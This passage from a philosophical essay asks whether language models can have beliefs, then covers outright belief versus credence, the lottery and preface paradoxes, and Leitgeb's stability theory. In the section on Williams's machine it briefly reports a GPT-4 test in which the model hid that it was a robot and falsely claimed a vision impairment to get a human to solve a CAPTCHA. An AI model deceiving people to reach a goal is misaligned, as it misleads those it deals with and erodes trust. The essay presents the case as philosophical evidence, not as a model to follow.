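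Other externalists do not require the intention. Millière and Buckner report Koch's suggestion that a model's design can take its place, since developers build the model to continue past usage, and Pepp's view that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also want theories of reference without conditions that suit only humans. One principle they propose is that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it used the name Muhammad, even while telling some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to that principle, but a less crude principle could take the conversation into account.

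### Aiming at truth

If a bridge collapses, someone who merely imagined that it was safe has made no mistake, while someone who believed it has. Philosophers often describe this difference by saying that belief aims at truth. This suggests another argument:

1. A state is a belief only if its job is to represent how things are.
2. The states of a language model have a different job, which is to predict text or to continue a character's part.
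3. So the states of a language model are not beliefs.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has defended both versions of premise 2. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that when we ask a model who was the first person to walk on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, and that "Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to that question. He is more open to talk of belief when a model is part of a larger system that can check its claims against the world. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two co-authors recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character might believe that a bridge is safe, but that wouldn't show that the model does, just as a playwright doesn't necessarily believe everything her characters believe.

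A related charge is that chatbots produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, from the University of Kent, explains that a liar has to care about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. But this charge is about a chatbot's statements, and even if all of them were bullshit, the chatbot could still have beliefs, just as a politician who bullshits about a bridge still believes there is a microphone in front of him.

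The best objection is that premise 2 confuses how a system came about with what it does, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about "just autocomplete". Natural selection favored leaving descendants, and it produced brains that keep track of where food is. Similarly, a network that has to continue inspection reports will do better if it keeps track of which cables are corroded.

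Still, a state can track something without having the function of representing it, and Millière and Buckner doubt that next-token prediction alone could give a model's states that function. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training can, because it retains internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. A defender of premise 2 can reply that human raters reward answers that look accurate, so raters who can't inspect the cable may score a confident mistake as highly as the truth. This reply is weaker where training includes a reliable check, as with mathematical problems that have known answers. Premise 2 could therefore be true of a model's states on one subject and false on another.

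Playing a part is also compatible with having beliefs. An actor can recite an engineer's lines without knowing anything about bridges, but if he has to improvise correct answers about a real bridge, he needs to keep track of the facts. This leaves open whether we should attribute the resulting beliefs to the actor, the character or something else.

### Williams's machine

Bernard Williams described a machine that keeps track of the truth but, he argued, does not believe anything. It comes from his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973), in which he lists five features of belief. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, sets them out roughly as follows:

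- Beliefs aim at truth.
- The most basic way to express a belief is to assert it.
- Belief and assertion can come apart, since people can keep quiet or lie.
- Beliefs can rest on evidence.
- Beliefs help to explain what people do, together with their projects.

Williams's machine has states that aim at truth and rest on evidence, and it expresses them by making assertions. But it has no will, so it can't choose to assert something insincerely. Williams thought we would grant it a kind of knowledge, but not belief. A simple example is a strain gauge that displays "OVERLOADED" whenever the load on a bridge passes a limit, and which may give a false warning because of a fault but not by choice.

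Belief may not require the ability to be insincere. A woman who takes a drug that makes her unable to lie still has her beliefs, and a toddler who has not yet learned to lie believes that there is juice in his cup. Williams's defender could answer that both of them still want things, and that their beliefs guide what they do as well as what they say. On this reading, the machine's inability to lie is only a symptom of its having no purposes of its own.

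Unlike with the strain gauge, nothing forces a language model's output to match whatever the model registers about the world, and a mismatch can even serve a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test in which the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

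This looks a lot like a lie, but the testers supplied the goal, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what caused its output. Even so, Williams's condition no longer clearly excludes current systems. To exclude them, a defender of Williams would have to argue that they have no will or no purposes of their own, since saying that they can't be insincere is not enough.

### Reckoning and judgment

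In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculating and classifying that computers do extremely well. Judgment is deliberate thought by someone who is committed to the world that her thoughts are about and takes responsibility for getting it right. His main subject is intelligence, but his account also suggests an argument about belief:

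1. To believe something about the world, a system must hold its representations answerable to the world. It must distinguish how it represents things from how they are, and defer to the world when the two conflict.
2. Current machines only reckon. Whether their representations are correct matters to the people who use them, but not to the machines.
3. So current machines do not have beliefs.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge can carry forty tonnes, then sees the deck sag under twenty. She concludes that her calculation is wrong, because she treats it as a claim about the bridge. A pocket calculator would have given her the same figure, but the sagging deck would not matter to it. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", and Brian Cantwell Smith, who draws on him, thinks that faster or more subtle reckoning will not change this.

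Coding agents seem to count against premise 2, because revising a program after an error message looks like deferring to the world. A defender of Brian Cantwell Smith could reply that an error message is just more input, and that the agent would respond the same way to a forged one. But so would a human programmer who had no reason to suspect a forgery. A better test is whether the agent checks the message against another source when there are signs that something is wrong with it. If it does, it is treating the message as evidence about the program, which is at least part of what the argument requires. Agents can do this to different degrees, and researchers can test for it.

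Premise 1 may also be too strong. The man who decided by coin toss that the bridge was safe took no responsibility for getting it right, but he still believed it. So commitment might be required only for believing responsibly. A defender of the premise can reply that even this man would change his mind if the deck began to give way, so he is answerable to the world in general, though he was careless in this case.

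That requirement is more plausible but also much easier to meet. A dog meets it when it digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries somewhere else, and a robot could do the same. If caring about the truth requires more, such as feeling bad about being wrong, then the argument depends on whether machines are conscious.

### Experience

Declan Smithies connects belief with consciousness directly. In "The Mental Lives of Zombies" (2012), he argues that a creature with no capacity for consciousness could not have beliefs, because it could not be rational. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

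1. Only a creature that can be rational or irrational can have beliefs.
2. Only a creature with the capacity for consciousness can be rational or irrational.
3. Language models have no capacity for consciousness.
4. So language models do not have beliefs.

Most people think that dogs and babies have experiences, so this argument doesn't exclude them from having beliefs. A person in dreamless sleep is a harder case, because she has no experiences but still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Smithies can say that she believes this because she is disposed to judge it consciously when she wakes up and considers it. A system that could never be conscious would have no such disposition.

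But the sleeper has many other dispositions, such as to answer questions about Paris and book the right train if someone woke her. Why should the disposition to have a conscious judgement be the one that matters? *Believing Bots* (2024) argues that AI systems can have dispositional, or standing, beliefs and not just dispositions to form beliefs. If so, the sleeper and the machine may have more in common than Smithies allows.

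Smithies's answer relies on a link between consciousness and rationality, and some of the evidence comes from blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about objects there far more often than they would by chance. Smithies holds that this unconscious visual information does not by itself justify believing that an object is there, whereas seeing the object would.

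A critic of premise 2 can instead suggest that the information in ordinary blindsight fails to justify a belief because the patient can use it to guess when prompted, but not to reason or plan spontaneously. A machine that could use its information freely would then be unlike the patient, even if it had no experiences. We can't tell from ordinary blindsight alone which explanation is right, because the patient lacks both conscious sight and free use of the information.

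Premise 3 is also uncertain, so someone who accepts the rest of the argument should be as doubtful about machine belief as about machine consciousness.

### The concept of belief

Donald Davidson set a different condition. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief. His example is a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds none. To be surprised, Davidson thought, the man must be aware that what he believed differs from how things are, which requires the idea that a belief can be false. His argument, with a premise about machines added, is:

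1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It can have the concept of belief only if it communicates with others about a world they share.
3. Language models do not communicate with others about a shared world in the required way.
4. So language models do not have beliefs.

Demin and Frolov (2022), in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, note that Davidson's arguments about animals and children, and the familiar objections to them, carry over to AI. Davidson accepted that dogs and infants have no beliefs. Suppose a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks at the wrong tree. We would normally say that the dog believes the cat is up that tree. Davidson asked which belief this is, for example whether the dog thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in the garden. He thought that nothing settles such questions without language.

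I would expect most readers to give up premise 1 before they gave up the dog's belief.

Dogs look for things where they last saw them and search elsewhere if they don't find them, and behaviour like this is most of what we use the word "belief" to explain. Young children are an even clearer case. In the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, a child watches a boy put away some chocolate and leave. Someone then moves the chocolate, and the child has to say where the boy will look for it. Children usually start to answer correctly at around four. Some psychologists think that children grasp false beliefs much earlier, in infancy, but we say that a three-year-old believes there are biscuits in the cupboard whether or not she can pass the test. Davidson could reply that this is only a convenient way of talking, but then he needs an independent reason to treat the child's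 case so differently from ours.

Marcus defends a similarly demanding view in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*. He argues that anyone who believes something can honestly assert it, and that anyone who can honestly assert something can also say, without consulting evidence, that she believes it. Dogs and infants are a problem for this view too, because they can't assert anything.

Language models may come closer than dogs to meeting conditions like these for belief. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which language models match people on tests of reasoning about what others believe. Davidson would not accept that passing such tests is enough for having the concept of belief, because he thought the concept depends on two creatures responding to the same objects and to each other's responses. A model that only exchanges text does not share objects with anyone in this way.

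### Which machines the arguments exclude

Searle's argument is the broadest, since it applies to anything that is supposed to understand just by running a program. When some critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras, he replied that the cameras would only give the person in the room more symbols to handle. But he regarded the brain as a kind of machine, and he allowed that an artificial system with the same causal powers could think.

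Smithies's argument excludes every machine from having beliefs only if no machine can be conscious. People who think consciousness requires living tissue will accept that no machine can be conscious, but those who think it depends on how a system processes information will expect the argument to exclude only some designs.

The remaining arguments already depend on how a system is designed and trained. Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems that learn from text alone, and Davidson's to systems that share no surroundings with the people they talk to. The argument from truth is more convincing about a network that has only been pretrained than about a chatbot whose developers have also trained it to be accurate. Williams's condition excludes instruments that can only report what they register. Brian Cantwell Smith directed his argument at existing AI methods and the successors that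 researchers had proposed, and it would not apply to a machine that really did defer to the world.

A robot might inspect bridges, correct its own mistakes, sometimes hide what it has found, and discuss the cables with an engineer standing next to it. Searle would still deny that its program gave it beliefs, and Smithies would deny that it had any unless it was conscious. But the other arguments would give us little reason to agree with them.

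## How outright belief differs from credence

A robot that inspects bridges might compute a probability of 0.98 that a bridge's cables are sound. Even if we count that number as the robot's credence, we can still ask whether the robot believes that the cables are sound. According to the Lockean thesis, it should believe this if and only if its credence reaches a certain threshold. A credence of 0.98 is high enough if the threshold is 0.95, but if the threshold is 0.99, the robot should withhold belief and keep inspecting the cables.

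The philosopher Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke, who made similar remarks in 1690. On a strong version, one threshold applies to everyone in every situation. On a weaker version, the threshold can vary, so that an engineer needs more confidence to believe that a bridge is safe than to believe that the canteen is open. Either way, the threshold has to be above one half. Otherwise the thesis would imply that people should believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

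### The lottery and the preface

In 1961 Henry Kyburg published a problem for the Lockean thesis. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99.

1. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose should be 999/1,000, or 0.999. This is above the threshold, so you should believe that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same goes for ticket 2, ticket 3 and every other ticket.
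3. By closure, you should also believe the conjunctions of these propositions, and so you should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. But you are certain that one ticket will win, so you should believe that too.
5. By closure again, you should believe that no ticket will win and that one will.

The Lockean thesis and closure conflict long before the contradiction arises. Your credence that the first ten tickets will all lose is 0.990, which just reaches the threshold. For the first eleven it is 0.989, so under the Lockean thesis you should not believe that they will all lose, but under closure you should. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same conflict arises in a lottery with more tickets.

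Three principles conflict here:

- A high enough credence makes it rational to believe a proposition.
- It is never rational to believe a contradiction.
- If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe their conjunction.

Few philosophers give up the second. Kyburg gave up the third, which let him say that a rational person believes of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. This causes trouble in ordinary reasoning. The engineer in the earlier example had credence 0.95 that her bridge's cables were sound, 0.94 that its deck was sound, and 0.90 that both were. The bridge is safe if both are sound. With a threshold of 0.94, she should believe that the cables are sound and that the deck is sound, but not that the bridge is safe. If someone asks which part worries her, she cannot name one. Kyburg could reply that small risks add up,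 and that an engineer who forgets this will eventually have a bridge fail.

Isaac Levi kept closure and gave up the first principle. He thought that believing something removes doubt about it, and that a low risk of error is not enough to justify this. Under a rule he proposed in the 1960s, a person lists the possible answers to her question and rules out an answer only if its probability is below q/n, where n is the number of answers and q, which is at most 1, measures how bold she is. If she asks which of the 1,000 tickets will win, each answer has a probability of 1/1,000. That is never below q/1,000, so she rules out nothing. But if she only asks whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers, and all but the most timid people can rule out a win. So what she should believe about ticket 1 depends on which question she asked, which many people find odd. Leitgeb's theory also keeps closure,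 by letting the threshold depend on the context.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the Lockean thesis by adding an exception for lotteries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Igor Douven proposed that high credence is enough unless the proposition belongs to a set whose members undermine each other. Lottery propositions do, because if the other 999 tickets all lose, ticket 1 must win. But Kevin Korb showed how to build such a set around any uncertain proposition. For "the cables are sound", the set also includes 1,000 propositions of the form "either the cables are not sound or ticket 1 will lose", one for each ticket. Each of these is very probable, but since some ticket must win, together they imply that the cables are not sound. Douven's exception would therefore rule out believing that the cables are sound, or anything else the engineer is less than certain of.

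In 1965 David Makinson described a case in which the first principle is harder to give up. Suppose an engineer writes a handbook containing 500 statements. She has checked every one and has a credence of 0.99 in each, but she says in the preface that some errors no doubt remain. If errors in different statements are independent, her credence that the whole book is correct is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so her credence that it contains an error is about 0.993. With a threshold of 0.99, she should believe every statement and also believe that at least one is false.

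It sounds natural enough to say that nobody should believe a lottery ticket will lose, but it sounds much worse to say that a careful author should not believe what she wrote in her own book. A defender of closure could say that her preface only admits that errors are likely, and that she should still believe everything in the book, including that it has no errors. But then she would believe the book has no errors even though she should be willing to give odds of about 150 to 1 that it has some.

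### Belief as certainty

The only fixed threshold that avoids both paradoxes is 1. On this view, people should believe exactly what they are certain of. If someone is certain of each of two propositions, she is certain of their conjunction, so closure holds. And nobody should be certain that a lottery ticket will lose, so the contradiction never arises.

Betting behaviour is evidence against the view that outright belief is credence 1. Suppose someone believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States, and a stranger offers her a bet in which she wins a dollar if she is right and loses a million dollars if she is wrong. If her credence is 1, she should accept, even if the possible loss is a billion dollars, because she is certain to gain a dollar. Most people who believe this about Fillmore would refuse, and refusing would not show that they had never believed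 it. Refusing the million-dollar bet makes sense for anyone whose credence is below about 0.999999.

Caution can't explain this refusal, because someone who is certain she will win sees no risk. A defender could say that the offer makes her less certain, so she loses the belief. In that case, offering a large enough bet on almost any belief could remove it.

The bet is one of Roorda's objections reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another is that a person can believe that Fillmore was the thirteenth president while being more confident that he either was or wasn't a president at all, which would be impossible if both beliefs required a credence of 1. A third is that conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so someone who believed that Fillmore was the thirteenth president would have to go on believing it even after reading a reliable list that put him fourteenth.

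### What outright belief does

If outright belief differs from both high credence and certainty, it should do something that they don't. Outright belief settles a question. The inspector who was 95% confident that the cables were sound kept looking because she hadn't settled whether they were. Once she believes that they are, she has an answer and needs a reason to reopen the question. If the cables turn out to be corroded, her belief was false, but her credence of 0.95 may have been exactly right for the evidence she had.

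Outright belief also entitles us to assert something without qualification. If the inspector tells a lorry driver "The cables are sound", he can complain when he learns that she only thought it very likely, because she should have said "probably". Similarly, it is strange to tell a friend before the draw that her lottery ticket will lose, let alone that it has no chance, although the probability that it will lose, 0.999, is higher than we can claim for most of what we tell people.

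Beliefs also supply premises for further reasoning. Michael Bratman, who writes about planning, points out that a man can think he will probably fail to move a log without believing he will fail. If he only thinks failure is likely, he plans for both outcomes. If he believes he will fail, he can arrange for a tractor and get on with something else.

People often seem to treat a probable claim as a settled premise. In experiments by Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy, some participants read that a character in a story had glimpsed an animal and thought it was probably a dog. They gave much the same estimate of how likely the animal was to chew slippers as participants who read that it was a dog. They also remembered that the character had not been sure, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The experiments don't show that people are right to reason this way.

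### Buses and gatecrashers

Whether it is reasonable to believe something outright also seems to depend on the kind of evidence a person has, and not just on how probable that evidence makes it. Suppose a bus hits your parked car at night. In one version, the Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses in the area and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. In another, the companies run equal numbers of buses, and an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time says that the bus was blue. Your credence that a blue bus hit your car should be 0.9 in both versions, yet it seems reasonable to believe it outright only in the version with the eyewitness.

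Lara Buchak argues that cases like this show that no purely formal rule can take us from credences to outright beliefs. She also notes that courts do not convict people on statistics alone. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 gatecrasher case illustrates the legal point. In a version with more lopsided numbers than his, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, only ten of them paid, and nobody recorded who they were. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the ticket price. He is 99% likely not to have paid, but it would be outrageous for him to lose the case on that evidence alone.

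One explanation is that the colour of the bus helped cause the eyewitness's testimony, whereas the accident had no effect on the companies' market shares. On Martin Smith's account, the relevant difference is that an eyewitness's mistake would call for explanation in a way that an accident involving a red bus would not.

However, the courts may have reasons for their rule that are unrelated to belief. If market share were enough to establish liability, the Blue Bus Company would have to pay for every accident without a witness, and the Red Bus Company would have little reason to drive carefully. The legal rule is therefore weak evidence about belief. Not everyone shares the judgement about belief, either. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre think it seems quite reasonable to believe that one's lottery ticket will lose.

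How people treat lottery tickets suggests that outright belief is not just high credence. Someone who knows that her chance of winning is one in a thousand keeps her ticket until the draw. If she then reads in a newspaper that another number has won, she throws it away. She treats the report, but not the odds, as settling the matter, even though newspapers might well misprint lottery numbers more than once in a thousand times.

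### Which attitude comes first

The Lockean thesis, as discussed so far, is a norm about what people should believe. A further question is what belief and credence are, and Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, distinguishes three positions. On the credence-first view, beliefs are a kind of credence, such as credence above a threshold. On the belief-first view, credences are a kind of belief, such as beliefs about probabilities. Jackson defends the third position, dualism, on which neither attitude reduces to the other.

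The credence-first view has the advantage of needing only one kind of state. But if believing that the bus was blue is just having a credence of at least 0.9 that it was, then anyone who should have that credence should also have the belief. Someone who accepts Buchak's judgement about the buses must therefore reject this form of the view.

In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) defend a belief-first view, on which the degree of a credence comes from the content of a belief. On this view, someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads might simply believe that there is a 50% chance of heads. An obvious objection is that a dog can be more or less confident that its owner is at the door, even though it has no concept of probability.

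Gilbert Harman suggested a version that doesn't require such a concept. He thought that believing one thing more strongly than another might just mean that the first belief would be harder to give up. Julia Staffel's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses a jar of red and black marbles in unknown proportions. If you have drawn twenty marbles and nineteen were black, you might be 95% confident that the last marble you draw will be black. If you have drawn a million and 900,000 were black, you will be only 90% confident, but this lower credence is much harder to shift because a few more draws will barely affect it. Harman can still say that in both cases you fully believe something about the chance of drawing a black marble, though this brings back the problem of the dog.

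In *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, Jackson and Tan support dualism with cases of people who believe something, have a low credence in it, and so believe that they shouldn't believe it. For example, a man might believe that a bridge will collapse under him, although he puts the chance at one in a million and thinks his belief is silly. If belief requires high credence, he can't be in this state. A credence-first philosopher will say that he is only afraid of the bridge. That is plausible if all he does is grip the steering wheel, but less so if he sincerely tells people that the bridge will collapse and plans his journeys accordingly.

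If dualism is true, we could discover all of a machine's credences and still not know what it believes.

### Fixed points for planning

Richard Holton's explanation of why a creature with credences would also need outright beliefs starts from intentions. He compares a family whose members phone each other all day to revise their plans with one that makes a plan in the morning and sticks to it. The first family can arrange a last-minute meeting across town, but its members often lose track of who is collecting the children. The second family is less flexible but gets much less confused. People with limited memory and attention can build further plans around intentions that stay fixed.

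Holton thinks outright beliefs do the same for reasoning. To believe something outright is to treat it as a live possibility and not to treat its negation as one. A commuter may admit a tiny chance that the bridge collapsed overnight, but he does not plan a second route in case it did. When the evidence forces him to, he can keep both possibilities open, which Holton calls partial belief. This takes effort and need not involve numbers.

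Such beliefs also have to be fairly stable, or nobody could base plans on them. Someone who has read the reviews and agreed to meet a friend at a restaurant shouldn't reopen the question because of one more review, though she should if she hears about an outbreak of salmonella. Holton accepts that this means ignoring some relevant evidence, because weighing every new review to decide whether it was worth considering would already be a way of reconsidering.

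Holton goes further than most belief-first philosophers and argues that people have no credences at all, at least in their explicit thinking. His evidence includes a study in which researchers asked experienced doctors how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given how common the disease is and how often the test is wrong. When the problem gave the figures as conditional probabilities, fewer than one doctor in ten got the answer right. When it gave them as numbers of women, about half did. Holton argues that if people updated credences by conditionalization, the first version should be easier, because it supplies the numbers they need. The result fits his view that people solve such problems by explicit arithmetic. It is weaker evidence against the view that credences guide us in familiar situations, such as crossing a road, but not in word problems.

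Holton's argument implies that an agent with ample computing power would have little reason to form outright beliefs, since it could keep track of every possibility. Mark Kaplan raises a similar challenge about people. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, so it is unclear what outright beliefs would add.

But the computing power would have to be enormous. A complete set of credences about n yes-or-no questions may require a number for each of 2ⁿ possible worlds. For 300 questions that is about 2 followed by 90 zeros, far too many for any computer to store. An agent can avoid much of this work by assuming that most questions are unrelated, but then it takes those assumptions for granted, much as Holton's commuter takes the bridge for granted. So his argument applies to machines as well as people, though a machine might be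 able to leave many more questions open.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly suggest that people reason with two systems. A slow, precise system uses probabilities for decisions such as retirement planning, while a quicker one uses outright beliefs for decisions such as buying groceries. A machine could also have both systems.

An agent with unlimited computation would still need some way to take in evidence. Conditionalization requires it to become certain of what it has learned, so it would at least treat its evidence as settled. Richard Jeffrey's rule avoids this by letting experience change credences without making anything certain. If such an agent followed Jeffrey's rule, it might have no outright beliefs about the world. Jeffrey thought ordinary talk of belief was a relic that we could probably do without.

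### A program that stores 0.96

Programs can already turn probabilities into unqualified statements. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) asks when we should call such a system uncertain, without assuming that it has a mind or consciousness. He separates uncertainty in a system's information from uncertainty in the system itself. For example, a man may be sure that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet although his evidence leaves it open. In Rosa's example from machine learning, people label product reviews as sincere or sarcastic and disagree about those containing "Thanks a lot". A network trained on their labels might still classify such a review as sincere, in which case the network isn't uncertain even though its data are.

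Rosa also argues that not all uncertainty involves probabilities. Maria, a young student, has learned that there are eight planets but not what any of them are. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she understands the question and is uncertain about the answer. But she has no credence that it is Jupiter, because she has never heard of Jupiter. Similarly, a medical program that can't represent probabilities could store the question of whether a patient has a disease, search its data for a proof either way, and keep the question open if it finds none. A classifier that can only output "mammal" or "not a mammal" can't keep a question open.

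A system that stores probabilities also has to reason with them as probabilities. If a program stores a probability of 0.9 that a patient has a disease, it should give a probability of 0.1 that the patient doesn't. If it gave 1 instead, we would have no reason to call it uncertain.

Suppose a program stores a probability of 0.96 that Quentin will make a new movie. Another part of the program outputs a plain English sentence whenever a probability is above 0.95, so the program outputs "Quentin will make a new movie". Rosa prefers to say that the program isn't uncertain at all, rather than that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty, because the 0.96 doesn't make it hesitate or hedge as uncertainty should. He thinks this is simpler. Anyone who says that a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts has to explain what happens when two parts disagree and the system always follows the certain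 one.

This verdict is most convincing in another of his examples, where a network reports a probability of 0.85 and the larger system then treats the proposition as true in all later reasoning. It is less convincing about the movie program if the program leaves out the probability only in its outputs. The program might still use the 0.96 to calculate the probability that Quentin will make a movie and that it will win a prize, or to decide how much to bet. The number would then function much as a credence should, and the program would resemble a confident person who leaves out the word "probably" when speaking.

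The rule that produces the flat sentence is a Lockean threshold for assertion. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, the program would state of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. If the program only displays these sentences, its stored probabilities remain consistent and it can keep using them. But if it also uses the sentences as premises and combines them freely, it can derive a contradiction. Its designer would then have to restrict how it combines them, as Kyburg would, or replace the threshold with a different rule.

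## Leitgeb: belief as stably high credence

A designer who wants the movie program to combine its sentences freely has to replace the fixed threshold with something else. Hannes Leitgeb's theory of rational belief offers a replacement. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, starts from three postulates:

- A rational person's outright beliefs are consistent and closed, so she believes whatever follows from them, including their conjunctions.
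- Her credences obey the probability axioms.
- The Lockean thesis holds of her: for some threshold r above one half, she believes a proposition just when her credence in it is at least r.

The lottery paradox seems to show that nobody can satisfy all three unless r is 1. But compare two claims, where Pr is a person's credence function:

1. There is a threshold r below 1 such that, for every Pr, the propositions with a credence of at least r are consistent and closed.
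2. For every Pr, there is a threshold r such that the propositions with a credence of at least r are consistent and closed.

The claims differ in the order of "there is" and "for every", just as "one key opens every lock" differs from "every lock has a key". The lottery refutes claim 1, since any threshold below 1 fails in a large enough lottery. It doesn't refute claim 2, which is all the postulates require. Many credence functions allow thresholds below 1; if none did, claim 2 would be uninteresting.

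### Staying probable whatever one learns

To find the thresholds that work, Leitgeb introduces the notion of a P-stable proposition. A proposition A is P-stable if and only if

Pr(A | B) > 1/2 for every proposition B such that A ∩ B ≠ ∅ and Pr(B) > 0.

In words, A stays more likely than not on the assumption of anything that has some probability and is compatible with A. Leitgeb's theorem says that, with finitely many worlds, a person satisfies all three postulates if and only if there is a non-empty P-stable proposition A such that

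she believes B if and only if A ⊆ B.

So A is the strongest thing she believes, and she believes exactly what it entails. Her credence in A serves as the threshold. (If that credence is 1, A has to be the smallest set of worlds with probability 1.)

Checking every B would be tedious, since eight worlds already give 256 propositions. There is a quicker test for sets with probability below 1. Such a set is P-stable if and only if its least probable world is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

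To see why, look for the evidence that would do A the most damage without excluding it. This evidence leaves only one world of A, the least probable one, along with every world outside A. If w is that world and W is the set of all worlds, the probability of A on this evidence is

Pr(w) / (Pr(w) + Pr(W \ A)),

where W \ A is the set of worlds outside A. The fraction is above one half exactly when Pr(w) is greater than Pr(W \ A). Any other evidence compatible with A leaves at least as much probability inside A and no more outside it, so if A survives the worst case, it survives them all.

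The theorem follows from the same test. Suppose A passes, and the threshold is Pr(A). A proposition that leaves out some world w of A has a probability of at most 1 − Pr(w). This is less than 1 − Pr(W \ A), which equals Pr(A), so the proposition falls below the threshold. Every proposition that reaches the threshold therefore contains A. If two propositions both contain A, their conjunction does too, so it also reaches the threshold, and closure follows.

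Suppose someone satisfies the postulates, but her strongest belief A has a credence below 1 and fails the test. Then A contains a world w that is no more probable than everything outside A. The proposition that w is not the actual world has probability 1 − Pr(w), which is at least Pr(A), so by the Lockean thesis she believes it. But A does not entail this proposition, since A contains w, and this contradicts the assumption that A entails everything she believes.

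### Eight worlds

Leitgeb's main example has eight worlds, w1 to w8, with credences 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002, 0.00006 and 0. If a P-stable set with probability below 1 contains a world, it also contains every world that is at least as probable. To find these sets, we therefore only need to add worlds from most to least probable and test for P-stability each time.

| Set | Its probability | Its least probable world | Everything outside | P-stable? |
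|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | yes |
| w1, w2 | 0.882 | 0.342 | 0.118 | yes |
| w1 to w3 | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.06 | no |
| w1 to w4 | 0.97994 | 0.03994 | 0.02006 | yes |
| w1 to w5 | 0.99794 | 0.018 | 0.00206 | yes |
| w1 to w6 | 0.99994 | 0.002 | 0.00006 | yes |
| w1 to w7 | 1 | 0.00006 | 0 | yes |

A proposition can have a higher credence than another and still be less stable. The set {w1, w2, w3} is more probable than {w1, w2}, but it fails the stability test. If the person learned that neither w1 nor w2 was actual, only w3 would remain, and the set's probability would fall to 0.058/0.118, or about 0.49. The worst compatible evidence for {w1, w2} is that w1 is not actual, which lowers its probability to 0.342/0.46, or about 0.74.

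The engineer's credences about her bridge were 0.90 that the cables and deck are both sound, 0.05 that only the deck is cracked, 0.04 that only the cables are corroded, and 0.01 that both parts are faulty. "The bridge is safe" is P-stable because 0.90 is more than the remaining 0.10. "At most one part is faulty" is also P-stable, because its least probable world has a credence of 0.04, which is more than the 0.01 outside it. "The cables are sound" is not P-stable, because its less probable world has a credence of 0.05, which is no more than the total credence of the worlds outside it. The workable thresholds are therefore 0.90, 0.99 and 1 (values slightly below 0.90 or 0.99 would also work). This rules out the threshold of 0.94, which left her believing that each part was sound but not that the bridge was safe.

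The engineer's credences do not determine which of the workable thresholds she should use. In a 2013 paper, Leitgeb required people to adopt the strongest P-stable proposition available, which is now known as the stability rule. In his later work, the choice depends on context. Staffel (2015) explains in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* that the relevant features are what is at stake, what the person is interested in, and what she is attending to. An engineer chatting over lunch might use 0.90 and believe that the bridge is safe. If she is about to sign the certificate, she might use 0.99 and believe only that at most one part is faulty. Two people with identical credences can therefore have different beliefs and both be rational.

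### The Humean thesis

In the 2017 book, Leitgeb builds the theory on a principle he calls the Humean thesis, after David Hume, whom some interpreters read as treating beliefs as steady dispositions. Informally, it is rational to believe just those propositions in which one has a stably high credence. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, state the formal version, for a stability threshold t, roughly as follows:

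A person believes A if and only if Pr(A | B) > t for every B that has positive probability and whose negation she does not believe.

Belief appears on both sides, so this is a condition on a whole set of beliefs, not a way to calculate beliefs from credences. Several sets can meet it for the same credences.

It also explains how the engineer can believe that the cables are sound even though "the cables are sound" isn't P-stable. Closure requires her to believe this if she believes that the bridge is safe. Learning that the bridge is unsafe would lower the probability that the cables are sound to one half. But she already disbelieves that the bridge is unsafe, so the Humean thesis doesn't require her credence in the cables to stay high on that supposition. Only her strongest belief has to be P-stable, because her other beliefs follow from it and so are always at least as probable.

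The stability threshold t is how probable a belief must remain under the worst supposition the agent takes seriously, while the Lockean threshold r is how probable it must be now. When t is one half, r can still be 0.90 or 0.99.

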